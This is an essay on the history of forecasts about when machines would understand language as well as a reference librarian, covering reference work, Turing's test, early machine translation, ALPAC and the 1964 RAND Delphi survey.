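# Forecasts of when machines will understand language as well as a reference librarian

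## What a reference librarian does and what a forecast must specify

In a 2004 interview reprinted by the linguistics blog Language Log, Craig Silverstein, Google's technology director, estimated that a computer as smart as a reference librarian was 200 to 300 years away. Researchers, engineers and librarians have made similar forecasts since the 1950s. They concern natural-language understanding, which here means a machine's ability to respond to ordinary human language in ways that fit its meaning. Whether a machine that does this understands anything is a separate dispute. The earliest forecast dates passed without such a machine. Silverstein's now looks far too late, because within two decades language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and able to generate answers, were doing much of a reference librarian's work. Comparing forecasts that were too early with ones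 that were too late requires a fixed description of what was forecast, and the reference librarian provides a fairly good one.

A reference librarian helps people find information. *Definitions of Reference* (2021), from the Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), a division of the American Library Association, defines the work as "providing assistance by using expertise in response to an information need." The job is a useful test of language understanding because anyone can ask about anything, in any words, and no stock of prepared answers covers every question. The librarian also needs world knowledge, the everyday facts that a sentence leaves unstated and that a listener needs to interpret it. People have also measured how well librarians do, so a machine's score can be compared with a human one.

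From here on, the librarian standard means handling the questions people bring to a library reference desk at least as well as a trained librarian. It excludes parts of the job that have little to do with language, such as making eye contact or walking around the library to look for visitors who seem lost.

### The work at the desk

The work starts with the reference interview, in which the librarian finds out what a person needs. RUSA's 2023 guidelines on librarians' conduct, reproduced with a Chinese translation in *RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版* (2024), explain why the initial question is not enough. People ask what they think a library worker can answer, what they are comfortable telling a stranger, or what they can put into words at that moment. Under the 2013 version, which *Reference Services* (Krug, 2017) appends to the policy of King University's libraries, the librarian lets the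 person finish, asks open questions ("Please tell me more about your topic"), and narrows the request with closed ones (a book or an article? current or historical?). The librarian then rephrases the request and asks whether that is right.

The librarian then chooses a source. Some rules for doing this are easy to write down. In *Toward an Expert System for Reference Service*, a 1989 plan for programming the skill into a computer, Richardson listed rules such as using Roget's thesaurus for synonyms and the *Dictionary of American Regional English* for dialect. He also cited a Maryland study in which librarians answered about 87.5 percent of questions from seven titles, and 57.5 percent from the *World Almanac* alone. The remaining questions are harder to plan for. The standard guide to reference books had grown to roughly 14,000 titles by 1986, and textbooks gave only the simplest rules for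 choosing among them. Richardson expected many experienced librarians, if asked how they chose, to reply "I just know".

Under the 2013 guidelines, the librarian finds out what the person has already tried, picks search terms, and checks the request for misspellings and factual errors. That last check is important for any comparison with machines, because a question with a false premise can still get a fluent answer. If the first search fails, the librarian and the person revise the terms together.

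The librarian then helps the person judge whether the material is accurate, current, authoritative and free of bias. But in *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* (1989), Whitlatch followed the library theorist Patrick Wilson in arguing that librarians mostly cannot verify what a reference book states, because that takes expertise in the subject. In Whitlatch's survey of five academic libraries in Northern California, librarians reported good subject knowledge in only 51.8 percent of transactions. Librarians can more reasonably vouch for the standing of a source than for the truth of each claim in it.

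Librarians should give the source with an answer, so that the person can check it and find more, but they often leave it out. For *Whatever happened to "Always Cite the Source?"* (2007), Agosto and Anderton telephoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada and asked each five simple questions. The librarian named no source in 86 of the 125 calls and gave a complete citation in only seven.

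When a librarian has no answer to give, they should say so, explain if the question lies outside what the library can do, and refer the person to a specialist or another institution. RUSA's *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians*, which its board approved in September 2025, still includes such referrals, with tax help and medical matters as examples.

### Taylor's four levels of need

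The best-known account of why first questions mislead dates from 1968. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, distinguished four levels of information need:

- The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction, perhaps unconscious, which the person probably could not put into words.
- The conscious need is a mental description of the problem, still ambiguous and rambling.
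- The formalized need is a clear statement of the question in concrete terms.
- The compromised need is the question as the person finally presents it, recast to suit what they suppose the library's files can deliver.

The librarian hears the compromised need first and must work back to the formalized need, and if possible the conscious one, before translating the result into a search.

One of Taylor's cases began with a request to verify that a place called P existed and ended as a search for information on rat repellents. Taylor doesn't describe the steps between, so suppose that the inquirer's firm stores grain in a warehouse at P. The visceral need is an unease about losses there. The conscious need is a muddle of chewed sacks, damp weather and complaints from the manager. The formalized need is the question "Which repellents keep rats away from stored grain in a wet climate?" But the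 inquirer doubts that a library can help with rats and is sure that it has a gazetteer, so the question at the desk is "Is there a place called P?" Answering "yes" would be correct but almost useless, whereas asking why P matters would probably bring up the rats within a minute.

Taylor thought the inquirer's purpose was probably the most important thing to establish, because people who cannot define what they want can usually explain why they want it. The librarian also needs to find out the subject, the inquirer's background, how the request maps onto the library's files, and what sort of answer the inquirer would accept. For example, an engineer who needs something in half an hour cannot use most kinds of answer.

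Taylor did not know how often first questions mislead this badly, and wrote that quantitative data on the process did not exist. Taylor's evidence came from taped interviews, each 60 to 90 minutes long, with special librarians and information specialists, chosen partly because their clients were highly motivated and asked substantive questions. The 2023 guidelines also state that users seldom begin and end with the same inquiry, but this is based on professional experience rather than measurement. It seems safe to treat hidden questions as common, but not to estimate a percentage from this evidence.

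### How often librarians get the answer right

Whether a machine does at least as well as a librarian depends on how well librarians do. The most famous figure comes from a test that Peter Hernon and Charles McClure published in 1986, in which reference staff did not know they were being tested. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) reviews the design. Graduate students posing as ordinary users visited 26 American libraries that held federal government publications, one public and one academic in each city. In each library, they asked reference librarians seven questions and government documents librarians eight, for a total of 390 over four months. All were factual or bibliographic questions that government publications could answer.

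The staff answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62 percent. Documents librarians answered 65 percent correctly and general reference librarians 59 percent. Of the 149 failures, 96 were wrong answers, 30 were "don't know" responses with no referral, and 23 were mistaken claims that the library had no suitable source. Of the correct answers, 89 percent came within five minutes. Hernon and McClure combined these results with earlier studies, whose scores ran from 50 to 62 percent, and proposed the "55 percent rule," which states that reference librarians correctly answer about 55 percent of the factual and bibliographic questions they receive.

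Librarians objected to nearly every part of this, including how it was carried out. The students may sometimes have questioned support staff by mistake, and the two groups of librarians received different questions, which weakens the comparison between them. Government publications are also harder to navigate than most reference material.

A more damaging objection is that the score depends on the questions. Andrew Hubbertz, whose argument Agosto and Anderton summarize, noted that researchers tended to discard test questions that nearly everyone or nearly no one could answer, which pushes the results toward the middle whatever the quality of the service. Other studies support the objection. Agosto and Anderton's five questions included the date of Valentine's Day and the name of the current governor, and librarians got 93.6 percent right. When Juris Dilevko and Elizabeth Dolan asked Canadian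 libraries about matters then in the news, such as the legality of selling a particular gasoline additive, librarians got 34.2 percent right. A "human baseline" can therefore differ by almost 60 percentage points depending on the questions chosen.

Whitlatch sorted 256 real transactions from five academic libraries and found that 11.3 percent were requests for a fact and 18.0 percent were requests to locate a specific citation. The other 70.7 percent were mostly requests for material on a subject or for help in using reference sources, which have no single correct answer. A machine that answered every factual question perfectly and failed at everything else would have handled about a ninth of these transactions. Thomas Childers, a pioneer of covert testing, estimated that such tests covered about one-eighth of desk work. Whitlatch's sample is small, and public libraries may well get more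 factual questions than academic ones.

The 55 percent rule is therefore a poor estimate of how good librarians are overall. It does show that they answered short factual questions less accurately than the profession assumed, and that a fair comparison must give librarians and machines the same questions.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast can be checked only if it specifies an event and a date. The forecast horizon is the number of years between when the forecast is made and that date. Silverstein's horizon was 200 to 300 years, which puts the event between 2204 and 2304.

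A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, the stated condition that decides whether the event has happened. Many forecasts about libraries lack one. *The future of reference service*, by Ford, Hester and colleagues, records a 1988 panel in Texas at which the engineering librarian Larayne Dallas thought it "some time distant when computers can answer questions". She gave no date and didn't say which questions counted. A contributor to C&RL News' *The future of reference III*, writing around 1990, was more specific about time, judging that artificial intelligence would not solve many problems for librarians in the next five to ten years, but didn't say how many problems counted as "many". Both forecasts may have been broadly right, but they were too vague for either to have clearly turned out wrong.

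A workable test of the librarian standard would be to put a representative sample of real desk questions to the machine and to trained librarians, and have judges score the replies without knowing which is which. Someone would still have to decide whether to compare the machine with the conduct RUSA recommends or with what researchers have observed librarians doing. For example, a machine that names its sources in half its answers would fall short of RUSA's recommendations, but it would still name them more often than the librarians Agosto and Anderton studied.

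Finally, a forecast should include a probability. Suppose two people in 2004 had each given a 50 percent chance of a machine librarian by 2204, but one gave a 1 percent chance of its arriving by 2024 and the other gave 15 percent. If an interviewer had asked for a single date, both could have said 2204, even though the second person thought arrival by 2024 was 15 times as likely as the first did.

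When researchers survey a group, they usually report the median forecast, the date with half of the answers before it and half after. If five experts answer 2010, 2015, 2030, 2100 and 2300, the median is 2030, while the average is 2091 because one answer is very late. A median can also include a reply of "never", which an average cannot. However, it shows little about disagreement, since the same median can come from a group that nearly agrees or from one split between optimists and people who expect to wait centuries.

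### Three events under one description

The phrase "a computer that can do what a reference librarian does" can refer to at least three events, even in a forecast that gives a date and a probability. The example of the inquirer asking about P shows how much these events differ.

On the narrowest interpretation, a forecast requires only that the computer find documents. Given the name P, it returns a list of gazetteers and articles, which the user must read. Computers were doing this before many of the forecasts were made. Barbara Ford told the Texas panel in 1988 that online database searching had already changed relations between librarians and their patrons, and by 2004 librarians were using Google themselves.

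Question answering is harder, because the computer must reply that P exists and say where it is, preferably with a source, whereas a search engine returns a list of documents. Question answering became widely available only years after search engines did. A correct reply of this kind would earn full marks in a test like Hernon and McClure's, but it would not solve the problem of the rats in the grain.

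A computer that understands the asker would find out why P matters and arrive at repellents. The writer in C&RL News considered this the weak point of the expert systems of the day, which were programs that applied hand-written rules. They could narrow a request, but they assumed the user's question was close to the actual need and could rarely reshape it completely. The computer Silverstein described would also do more than find facts, since it would know as much as a librarian about the world and the person asking.

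The date at which a forecast counts as met can differ by decades depending on how the forecast is read. Dallas's remark was already out of date in 1988 if "answer questions" meant finding documents, but it was sound if the phrase meant working out what a visitor needed. The librarian standard requires the computer to understand the asker across the whole mix of questions the desk receives, so success at look-up or factual questions is only partial progress.

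## 1950 to 1966: Turing's date, and translation promised within five years

The British mathematician Turing (1950) made one of the earliest and most exact forecasts about machines and language. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing proposed giving the man's part to a computer. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

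That puts the event at around 2000. The machine doesn't have to do very well, since Turing asked only that the interrogator be wrong three times in ten, and an interrogator who tossed a coin would be wrong five times in ten. He also specified a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup>. By his definition of capacity, that is a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the computer then running at Manchester.

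Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, points out that Turing never gave the number of interrogators and changed the players from one passage to the next. Gonçalves doubts that Turing meant the game as a practical experiment, and takes the 30 percent as a rough description of a future in which people speak of machines thinking without expecting an argument. Turing did predict that change too, for the end of the century. But he also wrote that he could only support his beliefs satisfactorily by waiting until then and doing the experiment, so it seems fair to judge his forecast by its numbers.

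### Turing's longer estimate

In January 1952 Turing joined a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. He now said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in the test with "no questions barred", as Newman put it. Diane Proudfoot recounts the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, and therefore calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around 2000.

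The test had also changed. In the discussion published as *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a jury replaces the lone interrogator and judges many times, sometimes facing a real man. The machine passes only if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Turing could, without contradicting himself, have expected a machine to fool three interrogators in ten for five minutes by 2000, but a jury no earlier than 2052. He may also have become more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a bad reception for the article had made him "excessively cautious". In 2025, about midway between those dates, researchers at UC San Diego reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed a Turing test, according to HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend*.

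Neither event matches the librarian standard. Turing's sample player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, then spends 30 seconds on an addition and gets it wrong by 100. In 1952 he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", which Proudfoot takes to include posing as a foreigner to escape awkward questions. These tactics help a machine in the game but would serve library visitors badly. A machine can also be penalised in the game for being too fast or too accurate, which wouldn't bother a library visitor. Translation is a closer comparison because the reader needs it to be right, whether or not it seems human.

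### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, IBM and Georgetown University showed the press a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards in Latin letters, and the computer, an IBM 701, printed an English sentence every six or seven seconds.

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a tiny system, with six rules and a dictionary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately. The Georgetown linguists, Léon Dostert and Paul Garvin, chose the sixty or so sentences in advance. Most concerned organic chemistry ("They produce alcohol out of potatoes"), and about twenty covered other subjects.

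Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and places for three codes. The first code selected a rule. The second and third were signals that the rules of neighbouring entries could check. One of the sentences that most impressed reporters came out as "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." Its second Russian word, *ugla*, shows how the program chose a translation:

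1. The program splits *ugla* into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*. The dictionary offers two equivalents for the stem, "coal" and "angle".
2. The stem's first code is 121. The rule for 121 is to check the second code of the next entry, and to print the first equivalent if that code is 221 or the second if it is 222.
3. The ending *-a* carries 222, so the program prints "angle". For coal the Russian ending would have been *-ya*, with the other code.
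4. The ending's own first code is 131. The rule for 131 is to look for a 23 among the third codes just before it. There is none, so the program prints the ending's first equivalent, "of", and places it in front of the stem, giving "of angle".

The same few rules produce the rest of the sentence:

| Russian item | English equivalents | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *vyelyichyina* | magnitude | only one equivalent | magnitude |
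| *ugl-* + *-a* | coal or angle; of or nothing | 222 on *-a*; no 23 before it | of angle |
| *opryedyelyayetsya* | is determined | only one equivalent | is determined |
| *otnoshyenyi-* + *-yem* | relation or the relation; by or nothing | 25 on the ending of the next word; no 23 before *-yem* | by the relation |
| *dlyin-* + *-i* | length; of or nothing | no 23 before *-i* | of length |
| *dug-* + *-i* | arc; of or nothing | no 23 before *-i* | of arc |
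| *k* | to or for | 221 on *radyius-* | to |
| *radyius-* + *-u* | radius; to or nothing | 23 on *k* | radius |

In the last two rows, the ending *-u* would normally produce "to", but *k* has already produced one, so the code 23 on *k* suppresses the second.

This procedure uses no facts about angles or coal. Before IBM programmed the rules, the linguists tried them on people in Washington who knew no Russian. According to *Electronic Translation* (1954), a report in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, these people translated correctly by following the written instructions.

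The rules also checked only neighbouring items and chose between at most two equivalents. The sample had no questions, negatives or compound sentences. Garvin stored forms such as "is determined" whole, which avoided analysing verbs. Hutchins judged that the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns with a larger dictionary. But Dostert and Garvin had fitted the codes for the other sentences, including the one about the angle, to this demonstration, and more work of the same kind would not have led to general coverage.

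### Dostert's forecast

Dostert told the audience that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic conversion of meaning between languages "may well be an accomplished fact" in "important functional areas of several languages". The forecast covered only certain kinds of text, though people usually remember just the number of years. Dostert added that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. He expected translation to start with separate dictionaries for technical fields, where words have fewer meanings, and thought scientific writing might need as many as a hundred rules.

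The forecast was for 1957 to 1959, but Dostert didn't say which areas were important or how good the translations had to be, and "may well" could mean almost any probability. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd was a little more concrete. In the New York Times story reprinted in Hutchins (1994), *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*, Hurd said the company would design a machine specially for translation, which should be ready within three to five years. The Georgetown scholars expected to finish the linguistic part by then.

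Dostert also had a reason to sound hopeful, since he wanted money for research at Georgetown. He got it in June 1956 through a National Science Foundation grant funded by the Central Intelligence Agency. A few months later his enlarged team examined the coding used in 1954 and abandoned it. By January 1957 the team had split into four groups with competing methods, so his project was still choosing an approach in 1957, the earliest year in his forecast.

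### Bar-Hillel's argument

The best-known case against such forecasts came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University. He thought that in June 1952 he had probably been the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time, at a cost of about $3 million a year. He thought many of them were pursuing fully automatic translation as good as an average qualified translator's, which he considered impossible.

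An appendix, Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gives the argument. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and at last finds it. "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or a small enclosure where children play. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. To translate the sentence into a language with different words for the two things, the translator must decide which one is meant.
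2. The surrounding words do not settle this by themselves. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had supposed that enough words on either side would fix the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers.
3. Readers decide by using world knowledge. They know that a toy box is too big for a writing pen and would fit in a playpen.
4. No dictionary or program made this knowledge available to a computer.
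5. Nobody could supply it in general. The computer would need a "universal encyclopedia", and even that would not be enough, because people infer new facts as they need them. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.
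6. Sentences like this do occur, so a translation service that promises human quality must employ a person to correct the machine's output.

A second pair of sentences supports the second premise. A program that used nearby words as clues might correctly interpret "pen" as the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand" because "inkstand" appears nearby. It would make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen", where that meaning is wrong.

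The third premise seems right, but the sixth is weaker than it looks. Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occurred, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He also said he was comparing averages, since human translators make mistakes too. If the hard sentences are rare, a machine could get every one wrong and still match the average translator by doing better elsewhere. This possibility had little practical importance in 1960, when Bar-Hillel estimated that the best methods left at least five or six words with several possible translations in a typical twenty-word Russian scientific sentence. He warned against taking comfort from the progress already made. Even if only four words remained open, with three options each, there would still be 81 versions to choose from, and the last part of the work would take many times the effort of the first.

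The fifth premise, that nobody had a serious proposal, matters most for forecasting. It was a fact about 1960, and it supports a forecast for the near future. Bar-Hillel went much further, writing that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen" and that the goal was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that even for scientific texts the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". This is a forecast just as Dostert's was, but it covers all future time instead of five years.

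In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the milder point that first-rate translation would require some notion of meaning. Other experts still expected automatic translators soon, and gave dates for them in a RAND Corporation survey.

### The ALPAC report

The American agencies paying for this research wanted to know whether to continue. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation sponsored the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964 under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee decided to judge the research mainly by its practical value, so it began by asking whether the government was short of translators.

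ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reports that about 500 translators were looking for work through the Washington employment office, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less.

Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC* that the committee then examined the machines' output. Readers could mostly decipher unedited translations, but these were sometimes misleading or wrong and took about twice as long to read as good human ones. When a document had more than 20 readers, their extra reading time made machine translation more expensive than human translation. Correcting the output first was no quicker. Documents sent through the Air Force's system took 109 days, mostly because of editing and production, while outside contractors took at least 65.

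ALPAC defined machine translation as producing a useful translation from source text with no human translating or editing. By that definition, there had been no machine translation "of general scientific text", and none was in "immediate prospect". The committee recommended support for aids to human translators, and Pierce separately asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for research on computers and language. Large-scale American funding for machine translation nevertheless stopped for about twenty years.

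Hutchins raises several objections to the committee's report. The committee considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian, and ignored businesses and other languages. It printed recent output next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones read better, although Dostert and Garvin had built that system around its sentences. It didn't mention that two of the four recent systems were still prototypes. It said the government had spent $20 million, but spending on actual translation research in the United States was probably nearer $12 or $13 million. When 22 translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, yet the main report quoted at length from one who disliked it.

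These are good reasons to think that ALPAC undervalued the research, but they do little to support the forecast. Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor. Seven years after Dostert's later date, editors were still correcting the output of the Air Force's system.

### When usable translation arrived

Dostert's forecast could be said to have come true in 1963 at the earliest, when Georgetown's system was installed at the Euratom laboratory in Italy, which would make him only four years late. But the system handled one pair of languages, while he had spoken of several, and it produced the kind of output that ALPAC's readers found so slow to read.

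*Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001) describes how researchers turned after 1966 to tools for translators and to systems that translated technical documents with human help. This was close to what Bar-Hillel had recommended. The larger change was replacing hand-written rules and codes like 121 and 222 with statistics. A statistical system uses large collections of human translations to estimate how often *ugla* corresponds to "angle", and English text to estimate which word sequences are common. It then picks the most probable sentence. Google opened a free statistical service in 2006 and in 2016 began moving it to neural networks, which learn from similar examples but take the whole sentence into account.

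2006 seems the fairest date for rough but useful machine translation of many kinds of text in several languages. That is 47 years after the later of Dostert's two dates. Unchecked machine translation as good as an average qualified translator's is harder to date, because quality still depends on the language and the type of text.

Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs world knowledge, or something that serves the same purpose, but wrong that no imaginable program could have it. Language models now routinely resolve sentences like the one about the pen. They learned enough about boxes and playpens by being trained to predict enormous amounts of text, a method Bar-Hillel did not consider, and nobody had to write them a universal encyclopedia.

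His practical warning has held up better. He advised against letting a machine translate ambiguous words by frequency alone, because the result would be smooth and grammatical but occasionally wrong, and readers would have few clues to where the errors were. He preferred a machine that showed a human editor all the possible translations, but developers mostly chose the smooth text.

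## 1960 to 1973: forecasts of automated libraries and thinking machines

In 1963, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that then worked mainly for the US military, began asking experts when they expected a long list of inventions. The list included automatic translators, a library that could look things up by itself, and a machine that could take an intelligence test printed in English. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) published the answers. Respondents had to give the year by which they thought each invention had an even chance of appearing, whereas Dostert had left his odds vague.

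### How RAND collected the dates

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The experts do not debate face to face, which Gordon and Helmer hoped would stop them from deferring to a persuasive speaker or defending an opinion only because they had already stated it in public.

They approached about 150 people, and 82 returned at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 were RAND staff and 7 were RAND consultants. The outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The largest professional groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), and mathematicians and logicians (14). The published breakdown has no entry for librarians or linguists, although some of the nine social scientists may have studied language.

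Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14.5 replies per panel and round. For science and automation, the rounds went roughly as follows:

1. Members listed developments that they thought possible within the next few decades.
2. Gordon and Helmer merged the lists. Each member then divided 100 percentage points among a series of future periods, to show when each development was likely to happen.
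3. Where the panel roughly agreed, Gordon and Helmer announced the result and asked anyone who disagreed to explain why. They sent the more important disputed items back to the panel, sometimes in new words.
4. They passed on the minority's arguments and asked for two dates, the year by which the event had a 50 percent chance of happening and the year by which it had a 90 percent chance.

For each member's second-round answer, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year when the chance of a development having arrived reached 50 percent, then took the median of those years. For example, a member might have given an automatic translator a 20 percent chance of arriving by 1972, a 40 percent chance between 1972 and 1979, and a 40 percent chance later or never. If the chance is spread evenly over the middle period, the total reaches 50 percent about three-quarters of the way through, in 1977. Gordon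 and Helmer also reported the quartiles, the dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.

### What the panels expected

Gordon and Helmer charted the events in order of their median dates and printed exact years for some of them. The printed years fix the others to within a few years:

| Event | Panel | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators | Science | 1971 to 1975 |
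| Automatic libraries, "looking up and reproducing copy" | Automation | 1974 to 1979 |
| Automated look-up of legal information | Automation | 1974 to 1979 |
| Automatic language translator with correct grammar | Automation | 1974 to 1979 |
| Central data store with wide access for information retrieval | Science | 1975 to 1983 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | Automation | 1990 |
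| Universal language that evolves from automated communication | Automation | 1990 to 2000 |

The two panels that considered translation therefore expected it within about 7 to 15 years. In 1954 Dostert had predicted three to five years, so the expected date was further away after a decade of work. The automation panel's condition of correct grammar is also weak, because a grammatical sentence can still mistranslate the original.

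The library item is an even weaker forecast of language understanding because it required only that a machine look up and copy material. This matches the narrowest of the three meanings of a machine librarian.

Under that narrow meaning, the panel did fairly well. Lexis, a commercial service for searching the full text of court decisions, began in 1973, slightly before the panel's median date for legal look-up. By the mid-1970s, librarians could also search large databases of article references by computer, though they usually had to fetch the article on paper. But Gordon and Helmer's summary of the forecasts for 1984 listed automated libraries that "greatly aid research" next to automatic translating machines, as if the two were about equally difficult. Translation was harder because it required world knowledge, while automated libraries needed mainly storage, indexing and copying.

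### The machine that could take an IQ test

The intelligence-test item comes closest to the librarian standard, because the machine has to read unfamiliar questions and answer them. It developed from a much vaguer question in the second round, when Gordon and Helmer asked when computing machines would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth. The median answer was 2030, and the upper quartile was "never".

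For the third round they replaced this with a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median fell to 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round they added that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. Between these rounds the panel saw a minority argument for an early date because researchers would by then have solved general pattern recognition.

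Much of the 40-year drop must come from the change of question, because a machine could score above 150 on a test without being the most significant intelligence on earth. Like Turing's game in 1950, the last revision avoided the question of whether a machine could really comprehend anything. Panel members no longer had to agree on that before dating the event, and the middle half of their answers narrowed from a span of 40 years to one of 16.

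A high score on an IQ test would not show that a machine could do most of a librarian's job. The test has a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the test-taker doesn't have to ask what the examiner wants to know, notice that a question is based on a mistake, or say which source supports an answer.

### How sure the experts were

Gordon and Helmer compared the years by which panel members gave an event a 50 percent chance with the years by which they gave it a 90 percent chance. The 90 percent year was typically 1.8 times as far away. If this ratio held for grammatically correct translation, the panel was 90 percent confident of having it by some date between 1982 and 1991. For the IQ machine, which the median forecast put 26 years away, the 90 percent date would be about 2011. Google's translation service of 2006 still often produced ungrammatical sentences, so even the panel's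 90 percent date for translation seems to have been too early.

The members' forecasts also varied widely. On average, the middle half ranged from two-thirds to five-thirds of the median wait. If the median forecast put an event 12 years away, the middle half would range from about 8 to 20 years, and a quarter of the members would expect to wait even longer.

### How much weight the dates can bear

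The automation panel was small, and its membership kept changing. It returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth, and some of the replies came from volunteers from other panels. The participation rates that Gordon and Helmer give imply that about 26 people took part at some point. Only about four answered all four rounds, and about eleven answered just one.

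This makes it hard to interpret the agreement that the method produced. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question to the automation panel, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to 73 percent of its original width, compared with 60 to 63 percent on the science, space and weapons panels. Some members may have changed their minds after reading the others' reasons, but the respondents and some of the questions also changed between rounds.

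Gordon and Helmer acknowledged most of this. They thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and they regretted asking for a single year for developments that would arrive gradually. A translation system, for example, can be usable for chemistry abstracts decades before it is usable for contracts. One respondent complained that people who agreed on every aspect of the technology could still give answers at opposite ends of the range because they had interpreted the question differently.

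They also worried that poorly informed members had diluted the judgment of the real experts, and proposed that respondents in later studies rate their own competence on each question. Harold Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975) casts doubt on this remedy. It describes a 1966 dissertation by Campbell, who asked people to forecast economic indicators and rate their confidence in each answer. Campbell found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy.

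Sackman also suggested that expertise might hardly matter. He asked graduate students in a course on computers and society to order the events on the RAND automation list by when they expected them to happen. He then measured the correlation between each student's order and that of the experts' median forecasts, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In classes of about a dozen, the median correlation was consistently around 0.70. Sackman concluded that informed students had given essentially the same forecasts as the experts.

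This striking result suggests that the panel's sense of which things were easier than others was fairly common knowledge by around 1970, but it doesn't show that the students would have given the same dates. They only ranked the events, so a student who expected every event 20 years later than the panel did, but in the same order, would have scored a perfect 1. The students also had about six more years of history to go on, and Sackman had not shuffled the list, which was already in roughly the right order. He described the exercise as informal and did not claim that the result was valid.

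Sackman cites an older experiment that did test accuracy. In 1950 Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick gave 26 people, from senior professionals to laymen, a questionnaire on 152 social and technological events. On short-term predictions, the better-informed half scored 56 percent and the rest 50 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 26 people, though, a modest advantage for the better informed would have been easy to miss.

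Sackman also warned that experts tend to give early dates to events they want to happen, and that organisers tend to recruit experts they already know. Both could apply here. More than half of the RAND respondents worked or consulted for RAND, and probably any researcher in 1963 would have liked an automatic translator.

Some later reviews have been generous. RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), counts automated translation among the study's many successes because automatic translators now exist. By that standard, almost any forecast succeeds if its subject is ever built, but the panels gave dates in the 1970s, and planners needed the dates. Bauman applies the stricter test of timing to population, noting that the panel expected 8 billion people by 2100, while the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. The study was therefore much too early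 about translation and about 80 years too late about population, so its respondents did not simply expect everything to happen fast.

### Licklider's library for the year 2000

The RAND panel had forecast a date for a library that could fetch and copy material, but the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was planning something much closer to a librarian. His *Libraries of the Future*, published by MIT Press in 1965, reported a two-year inquiry into what computers could do for the work of libraries, with the year 2000 as its target. Licklider and his colleagues did the work at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts. *Procognitive Systems* (Smith, 2015) traces the project to funding from the Council on Library Resources and its president, Verner Clapp.

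Licklider called his proposed replacement for the library a procognitive system. People would use computers to work directly with recorded knowledge instead of borrowing books. The system would handle facts as well as documents. It would also negotiate with users while they were still working out what to ask, roughly as a librarian does in a reference interview. Taylor published his account of the four levels of need three years later.

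Such a system doesn't have to understand ordinary English. It could negotiate through menus, or in a restricted language that users had to learn, as many library systems later did. A reader could reasonably say that by 2000 networks and search engines had delivered much of what the book forecast. The reader could also say that the negotiation, the part that matters most for the librarian standard, was still missing.

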